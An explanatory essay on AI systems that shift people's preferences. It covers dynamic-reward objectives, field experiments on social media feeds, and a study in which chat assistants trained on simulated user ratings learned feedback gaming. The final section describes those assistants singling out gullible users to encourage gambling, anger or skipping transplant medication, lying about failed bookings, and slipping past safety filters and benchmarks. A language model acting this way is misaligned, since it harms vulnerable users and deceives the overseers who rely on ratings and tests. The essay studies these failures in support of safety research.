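Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chat assistants, resembles final reward. Raters compare finished replies, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Because raters judge a reply only after reading it, flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission may already have influenced their judgement.

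*Myopic reward* counts only the person's evaluation of the next step, so a system that maximizes it can't gain by changing the future. It never exposes natural Bob to conspiracy content. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him that content. It also shows clickbait to trusting readers.

Retraining can also lengthen a myopic system's effective horizon, much as A/B testing can. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. If a platform repeatedly retrains such a predictor on the results of its latest recommendations and chooses videos by the new predictions, it is carrying out policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate predictions, the process converges on recommendations that maximize watch time over the whole session, even though the system only chooses the next video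 at each step.

### Objectives that fix the judge in advance

*Initial reward* scores every step by the person's starting cognitive state. This seems to remove the incentive to change people, because their later opinions don't affect the score, and it works if Bob starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and converts him again if he drifts back to his natural state. A therapy chatbot with this objective would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him about his preferences again every few months may not help, since he may repeat the ones the system has preserved.

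Optimizing for initial reward can also lead an AI to change a person, even though it is supposed to avoid this. The paper adapts an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10 points. But his initial, ambitious self values the poet's life most, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there.

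The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of giving him what he asked for. It also has no reason to stop, because the score doesn't include how he feels now. If he gave each step −10,000 points instead of −10, the assistant would behave the same way.

Final reward produces a stranger plan for Derek. The assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him, apparently so that he recovers his ambition in time to approve of the years he hated.

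*Privileged reward* scores everything by one chosen cognitive state, such as the one the person would be in if they knew more and thought faster. It gives good results if the choice is good, but someone has to make that choice. The person also may not stay in the privileged state. For example, if the designers privilege Derek's ambition, the assistant makes him a poet and he loses that ambition.

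*Natural-shift reward* scores each step by the cognitive state the person would have been in at that point without the system, averaging over the possibilities if there are several. (The penalty Carroll proposed in 2022 used a random feed to estimate this.) Its appeal is that the score follows people as they grow up and change their minds. But Derek would stay ambitious if left to himself, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. The objective also gives the system no credit for helping someone develop further than they would have on their own.

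### Objectives that limit influence

*Constrained real-time reward* maximizes the person's ratings at each step, but allows only policies under which their cognitive states develop with the same probabilities as they would without the system. By definition, this excludes influence on those states, including most of what a tutor does.

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, permits influence that is *unambiguously desirable*. A policy passes if, by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, its total is at least as high as that of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by one state's standards without becoming worse by another's.

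This extends an idea from the debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without force. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that they are better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that manipulation can produce that judgement, and proposed that the person should approve both before and after the nudge.

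This rule protects Bob. By natural Bob's standards, each exposure scores 110 points less than doing nothing, so any policy that includes an exposure fails. The same calculation also rules out every nudge for Diana.

The rule doesn't always lead to inaction. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. The system may then encourage either career. But if the system could also make Taylor love indecision, the Taylor who loved it would rate being stuck above either job, and neither kind of encouragement would pass. A policy has to be acceptable from every cognitive state the system can produce, including states it could produce only by manipulation, so helpful policies are less likely to pass when a system has more ways of changing people.

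### Unwanted influence or inaction

The table shows what each objective recommends. Bob and Diana, who start in the natural and tired states, share a column because their numbers are the same.

| Objective | Bob and Diana | Derek | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | expose or nudge, from three steps on | leave him alone | news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | expose or nudge | poetry until the last step | news |
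| Myopic | do nothing | poetry | clickbait |
| Initial | do nothing | poetry | clickbait |
| Privileged | depends on the state chosen | depends on the state chosen | depends on the state chosen |
| Natural-shift | do nothing | poetry | clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | do nothing | leave him alone | news |
| Unambiguously desirable | do nothing | leave him alone | news |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The first half of that conclusion is well supported, because each of the first six objectives has at least one bad case, and one is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in general.

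The evidence that the two cautious objectives are too cautious is weaker. The paper marks how acceptable each recommendation is, while noting that readers may disagree. By those marks, the two objectives do well with Bob, Derek and clickbait, and tolerably well even with Diana, partly because most of the examples involve influence people would want to avoid, so doing nothing is usually right. The stronger argument is that a rule that usually recommends inaction defeats the purpose of systems people use in order to change, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

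Inaction is also hard to define. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have compared these algorithms with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. The paper's clickbait example uses ordinary news as the default, a choice the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. With the made-up numbers above, changing the default reverses the result. If the default is the clickbait the site already shows, switching to news lowers the trusting reader's total from 6 to 5 points a step, so the switch fails the test of unambiguous desirability and the clickbait stays.

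The paper doesn't prove that every possible objective fails, and its tone is fairly hopeful. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to weigh those wishes. The paper suggests aiming for AI systems that make similarly acceptable trade-offs, even if nobody can define the best trade-off.

### Objections and later proposals

Even if Bob's numbers are right, a defender of real-time reward can conclude that he is better off as a conspiracy theorist only by assuming that a person's good is the sum of their momentary evaluations and that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth the same as 100 from natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

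The defender might add that natural Bob would have given the first exposure a lower score if he objected strongly enough. He would have to rate it below −8,900 to prevent his conversion over 100 steps. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

An ordinary Markov decision process can treat the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world, and the paper proves that any of these objectives, once chosen, can be rewritten in that form. A more technical objection is therefore that the new model is unnecessary. However, the designer still has to choose the objective first. Scoring each step by the person's cognitive state at that step may look neutral, but it amounts to choosing the real-time reward objective.

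One compromise is to average over a person's different selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Pettigrew's proposal to weight the values of past, present and expected future selves, and notes that a system which learns only from historical preferences gives all the weight to the past. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to historical preferences left the population worse off, and rapidly updating the AI's model of its users may offset some of the loss. This is further evidence against initial reward, but rapid updating brings a system closer to real-time reward, the objective that led to Bob's conversion.

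The result in Bob's case also depends heavily on how his two selves are weighted. If they count equally, constant exposure averages 0 points a step and doing nothing averages −45, so the system should convert him. Natural Bob's preferences would need about 65% of the weight to change that result. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) presents the same problem for AI companions as a dilemma about how to weigh present against long-term well-being.

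*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at why a preference changed. Two groups of participants used fewer of the available features in their later moral decisions than in their earlier ones. They may have stopped thinking carefully, in which case an AI should follow the earlier decisions, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Their choices fit both explanations, much as the same payoffs fit both Bob and Diana, though these participants were real people.

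*Constructive Alignment* criticizes the test of unambiguous desirability, saying that it would often recommend inaction. That criticism is fair, but the paper goes too far in claiming that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the first part of the test, but it can fail the second, as it does for Taylor.

Besides a cap on influence and a requirement of later endorsement, *Constructive Alignment* proposes three constraints. A system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants and deeper values against each other. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should favour keeping their options open. It also shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences.

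The constraint on factual errors can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would normally give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any. It does this with information that the payoffs leave out. It wouldn't help with Ruth's enriched drug, which changes what she wants without misinforming her. The paper also leaves it to designers to decide how to measure error and how much conflict between wants and values to allow.

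*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) evaluates a person's situation instead of their satisfaction. Its criteria are whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. Diana's trainer might meet these criteria if she can switch it off when she is tired. Whether Bob's feed meets them depends on details the example omits, such as whether he could turn off the conspiracy content before it changed him.

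People also have preferences about being influenced. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the trait respondents disliked most was actively advancing a position and trying to influence users, though only 18% opposed it. Some of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted the AI to be impartial.

The dynamic-reward model can record such wishes only indirectly, through the scores people give to individual actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can also score a change from one cognitive state to another. Natural Bob could then object to the conversion itself, as well as to the content. But influenced Bob might score his conversion highly, and the designer would again have to choose between them.

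## Experiments on real social media feeds

Nobody has measured effects on a real platform as large as those in the models, where a single exposure to conspiracy content converts Bob and a few provocations polarize a left-wing reader. Researchers have altered the feeds of hundreds of thousands of people at random, or paid them to stay away, and most of the resulting changes in mood and opinion are smaller than 0.15 standard deviations. A change of 0.1 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The signals also tend to move separately. For example, a feed can hold people longer without making them happier, and it can show them posts they say they don't want.

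### Mood

For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others fewer with negative words. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own updates, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly one emotional word in every thousand. Critics asked whether users had given informed consent or could have opted out, and PNAS acknowledged those questions in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

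The researchers concluded that emotions spread through a feed without people's awareness. Their measurements don't fully support this, because people can match the tone of what they read without feeling it. For example, someone whose friends all seem miserable may hold back a cheerful update out of tact. Both groups also wrote less overall than users with unaltered feeds, even the group whose updates became more cheerful. Rewarding a recommender for activity would therefore not have favored this way of cheering people up.

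Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, asked people directly about their mood. Before the 2020 US election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% for deactivating their accounts for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for deactivating for only the first week, so that everyone experienced leaving. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

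Staying off Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result missed the planned threshold once the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Effects of this size are equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook gain is a little over a fifth of the average gain from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from staying off Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

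So Facebook seemed good for these people judging by their habits, but very slightly bad judging by their moods. Phone tracking showed that about three quarters of the time saved from Facebook, and all of the time saved from Instagram, went to other apps, so the experiment mostly compares these platforms with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing rather than with time offline. Fewer than 1% of invited users completed the experiment, so the results may not hold for people who would never agree to leave.

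Asking people whether they still want a platform after a break from it is like asking Ruth about her drug after some time without it. In an experiment published in 2020, Allcott and three other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Afterwards, these people used Facebook less than the control group and valued it less, as measured by the payment they would accept to give it up again.

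One explanation is that the break weakened a habit that daily use had kept up. Others are that people learned how little they missed, or that they played down the value of something they couldn't have. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but on any of them, what people will pay for a platform depends partly on whether they have been using it. A company that surveys only its current users will tend to get a higher figure than it would from people who had taken a break.

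Each of these participants left a platform that their friends went on using. Felton (2026) argues that such experiments miss the main concern of social media's critics, which is its mass adoption by American teenagers. If a whole school gives up Instagram, the social life around each pupil changes too. Most participants in this research have also been American or Western European. In *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan a worldwide field experiment, after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

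### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. Each participant saw a mix of the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. For each post, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

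Overall, users preferred the ranked posts to the newest ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the newest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking that increased engagement also showed people political posts they said they liked less.

The ranked posts made readers angrier (by 0.27), sadder (0.09) and more anxious (0.12), but also happier (0.12). They also worsened readers' view of their political opponents (0.17). The researchers had predicted that readers would be happier and calmer, reasoning that platforms keep whichever ranking brings people back and that good moods should bring them back. Instead, the ranking seems to have favoured posts that stir up feelings of any kind.

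These people used Twitter at least a few times a week. If its ranking had changed their tastes to match the posts it promoted, they should have liked the political posts it showed them. Their objections suggest that it hadn't, or not completely. The comparison is imperfect because the ranking may have led them to some of the accounts they followed, and so influenced the newest-first feed too.

Milli and colleagues then worked out what would happen if a platform ranked by stated preference. From each person's twenty or so posts, they picked the ten that the person most wanted. These posts made readers happier and less angry than Twitter's selection did. They also contained less political hostility, but nearly all of the reduction was in hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in Twitter's selection, and fewer posts came from political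 opponents. The feed that did better on both mood and stated preference was therefore also more one-sided. The researchers avoided most of this problem by choosing the less hostile post when two were equally wanted.

### Political opinions

During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. The experiment included more than 20,000 users of each platform. In related experiments on Facebook, the researchers removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. The newest-first feed changed what people saw and lowered their engagement, but none of the three feed changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. When published in 2023, the results were the best evidence that feeds don't change people's politics. But Milli and colleagues point out that the experiments don't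 measure one way a ranking could affect people. It may change what everyone chooses to post, and so affect even the people who have switched it off.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four that the site offered, up to a total of five videos. Some got three options from the same side as the last video and one from the other, while others got two from each. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people a series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

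The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but barely affected their attitudes. The choice of first video did move the opinions of moderates, so the method could detect persuasion. However, a session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for recommendations to shift attitudes. In comparison, Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender used more than five posts just to identify which side a user was on.

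Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a clearer effect by separately testing what happens when people turn an algorithm on and when they turn it off. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the newest-first feed.

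Among people who started on the newest-first feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12. For example, 25.2% of those who were switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept their old feed. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties didn't change. There was no clear change in well-being either. The estimate was a decline of 0.033, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.07 in either direction, so X could still be affecting mood as much as Facebook did in the deactivation experiment.

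Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, which matches the Meta result. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by the accounts people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7% of people newly switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. If the first group had gone back to the newest-first feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% higher than in the second group. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from accounts it led them to follow.

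This is good evidence that a person's feed stays changed. The evidence that opinions stay changed is weaker, because the experiment assigned no one to switch the algorithm on and later off again. Those who turned it off had already been using it, and they differed from the newest-first group in age and education, and probably in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to be in control. Perhaps the algorithm had never changed their opinions much, so there was nothing to undo. A longer experiment could settle this by returning the people new to the algorithm to their old feed and asking them the same questions a few months later.

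### Did the feeds learn to change people?

Russell worries that recommenders change people because training rewards them for it. None of these experiments tests that directly, because the researchers randomized which feed people got but had no control over how the platform had trained the recommender.

Evidence about how the systems work suggests that the shifts were accidental. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm considered only immediate engagement, ranking each post by predicting whether the user would respond in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the newest-first feed, so they could have ranked highly because they were already popular, without changing anybody. The conservative slant may also reflect what X's owner wanted, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results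 depend on the owner's preferences.

Learning could still have happened more slowly through the company's A/B tests, as it did through selection among Krueger's myopic agents. When simulated readers were provoked, their clicks dipped and then rose, and researchers could look for the same pattern in real feeds. A platform could also train two recommenders on the same records, one with a short horizon and one with a long one, and compare how far their users' opinions move. Outside researchers can't run this comparison without access to the platform's training.

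### Rankings designed to do better

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can know exactly what a feed's ranking optimizes. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that William Brady led with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans around the 2024 election. Participants got a newest-first feed, a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement, or a "diversified" feed that showed less from very frequent posters and fewer toxic posts.

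Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But they didn't post, like or share significantly differently. After the election, they enjoyed Bluesky less than people with the diversified feed did.

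In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. For six months around the same election, a browser extension changed the feeds of desktop users. The 9,386 participants included a control group with normal feeds. One ranking promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

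Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. This change is small but would offset about two and a half years of the average widening in the United States. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.038), and their well-being didn't detectably change.

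The added news and a ranking that challenged political stereotypes accounted for most of the bad experiences. The ranking that favoured compassion over insults reduced hostility by 0.042 with no clear loss of satisfaction, so reducing hostility doesn't always conflict with keeping users satisfied. Stray and colleagues think their trial ran long enough for users to adjust to the new feeds, which usually takes about three months. They expect a larger effect if a whole platform made the change, because people would adapt what they post. But the extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media.

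A company that required every signal to improve would have rejected several of these alternatives. The table shows how the signals changed in four of the comparisons.

| Comparison | Engagement | Users' opinion of the feed | Mood or well-being | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues: Twitter's ranking instead of newest-first | more time, in Twitter's own tests | slightly better overall, worse for political posts | more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety | worse view of opponents |
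| Gauthier and colleagues: X's algorithm switched on | higher | not reported | no clear change | more conservative on policy and news |
| Northwestern University: engagement-based feed instead of diversified | no clear change in users' own activity | less enjoyment after the election | not reported | more outrage in the feed |
| Stray and colleagues: alternative rankings instead of normal feeds | lower on Facebook and Reddit, higher on X | slightly worse | no clear change | slightly less hostility between parties |

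The signals did not all improve together in any of these comparisons. This is somewhat reassuring about the feeds people have used so far, but these rankings were designed mainly to increase engagement, with little incentive to raise anything else. Training a recommender on clicks, survey answers and return visits together, as Meta has begun to do for Reels, gives a greater reward for changes that raise all three. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on that combination.

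Averages could also hide such a change. If a feed raised every measure by two standard deviations in 2% of its users and did nothing to the rest, each average would rise by only 0.04 standard deviations. To find those users, researchers would have to check whether the same people moved on every measure.

### Users who steer their feeds

Real people consider what a recommender will infer from their clicks, whereas simulated readers click only according to their tastes. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) cites experiments by Sarah Cen, Andreas Haupt and their colleagues as evidence that users behave strategically. Cen's team built a music player and told some participants that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as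 the second. Nearly half of the participants said they also try to influence recommendations in daily life, and some ignore things they enjoy to avoid getting too many of them.

This is a real objection to treating users as passive, and it also makes their behavior harder to interpret. Users may like something to influence what they are shown next, or skip a song they love. Engagement and approval can then be poor evidence of what users prefer, even if nobody's tastes have changed.

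Shirali models when steering works. In his model, a person deliberately decides whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they continue. Suppose someone wants calm music while working but also likes a distracting singer. Once they start, they play an average of ten songs by the singer, or four calm songs. An algorithm that maximizes listening will keep offering the singer if the person always accepts. If they always accept calm music, they have to accept the singer less than 40% of the time to make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, because 0.4 × 10 = 4.

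With each refusal, users give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. The recommender that provoked left-wing readers also accepted a short-term loss for a later gain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a session with the singer is worth 3 points to the listener and a calm one is worth 5, and that two refusals are enough to teach the algorithm. The listener loses 6 points by refusing and then gains 2 per session, so they come out ahead only if at least four more sessions follow. Shirali proves that his model has a critical horizon of this kind. People who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, and the rest end up serving its objective. An "I don't want this" button that takes a little effort to press can shorten the horizon considerably.

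People in the model want the same things throughout a session, so it can't be used to predict whether the listener would still refuse the singer after months of hearing her. On X, the people whose opinions shifted had chosen the newest-first feed over the default. After the algorithm was turned on, some of them followed the conservative accounts it showed them. Following accounts is one of the main ways people control what their feed shows, and it was also how the algorithm could keep influencing them after it was turned off.

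## Language models trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat assistants to earn high ratings from simulated users and recorded what the assistants learned to do. Unlike the researchers who altered real feeds, they controlled all of the training, but they had no real users.

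Companies have an incentive to train on users' ratings because thumbs-ups are free, whereas they usually have to pay people to compare replies. But some users may give a thumbs-up to a reply that harms them. Williams and colleagues call people *gameable* if harmful tactics can get them to give positive feedback.

### The training loop

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

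1. The assistant replied to simulated users in situations that another model had written in advance. There were about 130,000 situations, so the assistant never met the same one twice.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Training ignored the rest, since real users rate only a few of their conversations.
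4. Training made the assistant more likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-up, and less likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-down.

Williams and colleagues repeated these steps with each updated assistant until ratings stopped rising. They evaluated the version with the highest ratings, because a company would release that one.

For the fourth step, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only separate examples of good and bad replies. The usual method needs comparisons between replies, which thumbs-ups don't provide. An earlier version of the experiment trained the assistant to imitate the best conversations. It gave similar results more slowly, so the findings don't seem to depend on the training method.

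### What the assistant learned in four settings

At first, Williams and colleagues made every user gameable.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | a strong urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | support for the urge | to encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | wants a table, room, flight or ticket, but the booking system fails out of sight | no mention of an error | to claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
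| Advice on a risky action | unsure whether to try smoking, say, or skip some medication | good feelings after taking the risk | to leave out the drawbacks, so that the user went ahead |
| Political questions | asks a question that reveals their politics | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the assistant behaved well in almost every conversation, apart from some in the advice setting, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In a later experiment on the most dangerous therapy topics, the rate of harmful replies to gameable users reached 100%.

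This happened even though safety training had discouraged the highest-scoring replies and the assistant had no way to search for them. Its replies varied at random, so some were slightly more indulgent than others, and each round of training amplified the difference.

### Two gameable users in a hundred

Some users aren't gameable, especially in therapy conversations. Many people with a gambling problem would rate a hard truth above encouragement that they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user. The chatbot could read notes about each person, like those a memory feature keeps. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The two kinds also rated replies differently. In conversations about overspending, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of it, and the others wanted to hear that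 they shouldn't do it.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognize them. It encouraged their harmful behavior and treated the other 98% well. For example, a restaurant owner called Mateo writes that he keeps shouting at his staff and his wife, and wants to stop. The assistant's reply to this same message depends on the notes about him. If the notes describe him as receptive to feedback, it praises his courage and offers to explore the causes of his anger. If they describe him as thinking the chatbot's advice is infallible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

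The reward favors targeting. An assistant gets high ratings from both groups only if it encourages the 2% and is honest with the 98%, because treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group.

Training on extreme ratings can also give a small group of users a lot of influence. If the top sixteenth of conversations (6.25%) is chosen from all users together, and gameable users give the highest ratings, then the 2% of users who are gameable supply nearly a third of the thumbs-ups (2 ÷ 6.25 = 32%).

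The notes made gameable users easy to spot, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious clues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. In another version, the two kinds of user began with identical notes and messages, and differed only in how they responded later. With these weaker clues, the assistant behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, who hadn't rewarded it for doing so.

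### Average ratings and spot checks

As with social media feeds, an average can hide a large change in 2% of users. In a made-up example where gameable users' ratings rise from 4 to 9 out of 10 and everyone else's stay at 7, the average rises only from 6.94 to 7.04. Breaking the ratings down by type of user would make the new version look even better, because the least satisfied group would now be the most satisfied.

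Reading conversations would work better, but only if the company read enough of them. Suppose every reply to a gameable user is harmful and every other reply is fine. A reviewer who reads 50 therapy conversations at random has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong, and needs to read 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful reply. On a general-purpose assistant, perhaps only one conversation in fifty is about this kind of problem. The reviewer would then have to read about 7,500 conversations for the same 95% chance, and would find three harmful replies on average. Those three would look like occasional mistakes, and nothing in them would show that the assistant had picked out these users.

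A better test would be to send the same message twice with different notes, as in Mateo's case. But a reviewer has to guess which detail to change, and few would think to try a favorite color.

### Advice that changes what the person does

In therapy talk, the user already has the urge and the assistant only has to approve of it. In the advice setting, the user hasn't decided, and the assistant's first reply affects what they do. A language model estimates from this reply how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation picks the outcome at random with that probability. The user then reports what they did and how it felt, and the assistant replies again. The assistant's score is the average rating of its replies.

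In one conversation, a transplant patient considers skipping a day of the medication that stops their body from rejecting the new organ. The trained assistant says missing one dose probably won't make a big difference. The patient skips it and reports feeling liberated, and the assistant congratulates them.

A reply that is less popular at first can earn higher ratings overall, as with the simulated news recommender's provocations. Suppose the patient knows the medication is critical, so they would rate a warning against skipping a dose 7 and reassurance about skipping it 6. They would rate the next reply 6 if they took the dose and felt the side effects, but 9 if they skipped it. The two ratings then average 6.5 with the warning and 7.5 with the reassurance, so an assistant trained on both would encourage the patient to skip the dose.

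Of the four settings, this one most closely matches a system that shifts several signals at once. The patient acts on the advice, feels good, says so and rates the assistant highly. But these signals aren't independent, because the instructions for simulating ratings said that the user was emotional and rated replies by how they felt, so mood and approval would almost always match. The conversation also ended long before the patient's body could have rejected the organ, so the harm never affected a rating.

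Williams and colleagues built the pleasant experience into the simulation and concede that this is unrealistic, because risky actions often go badly straight away. They suggest that an assistant could learn which users would enjoy the risk in the short term and encourage only them. That is plausible given the therapy results, but they didn't test it in the advice setting.

They also didn't measure whether anyone's wants had changed, so they avoid the word "tampering", which they reserve for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. They call what they found *feedback gaming*, in which the assistant exploits flaws in how people rate. A user who starts gambling because the assistant advised it might well come to want to gamble, as Ruth came to want her injections, but two exchanges are too few to show this.

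### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as three quarters of the data, the assistant remained about as harmful in therapy conversations. They also had a stronger model remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but in therapy conversations and political questions the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that the stronger model missed.

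In the booking tasks, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead. When it failed to find tickets for a film festival, it said that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. The incentive remains after each fix, so the behavior returns in a form that is harder to detect.

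Standard tests gave little warning. The published version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) includes scores on a test of toxic language and a test of sycophancy, which measures how far a model's quiz answers shift to suit the user's opinion. Lower scores are better on both tests.

| Assistant | Sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
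| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The assistant that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The one trained with safety data scored best, but it still encouraged harmful behavior. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

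### How far the simulation can be trusted

The instructions to the simulated raters nearly specified the result, since a rater who is told that the user wants approval for overspending will reward that approval. Like the experiment with the simulated news recommender, this one shows that a system learns to obtain such rewards where they exist, but not how many real people rate this way. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and 2% of a service with 100 million users is two million people. They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. These cases suggest a link, but a handful can't show that the training was responsible. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a better-documented example with real users.

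Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. Flattery from either side of a real conversation led to more from the other, but in simulated conversations the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how easily people go along with an assistant and underestimate how far flattery can escalate in a long conversation.

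Williams and colleagues trained only small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the assistants were not much more harmful. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Larger models would not necessarily be more manipulative, because more capable models might also be better at refusing.

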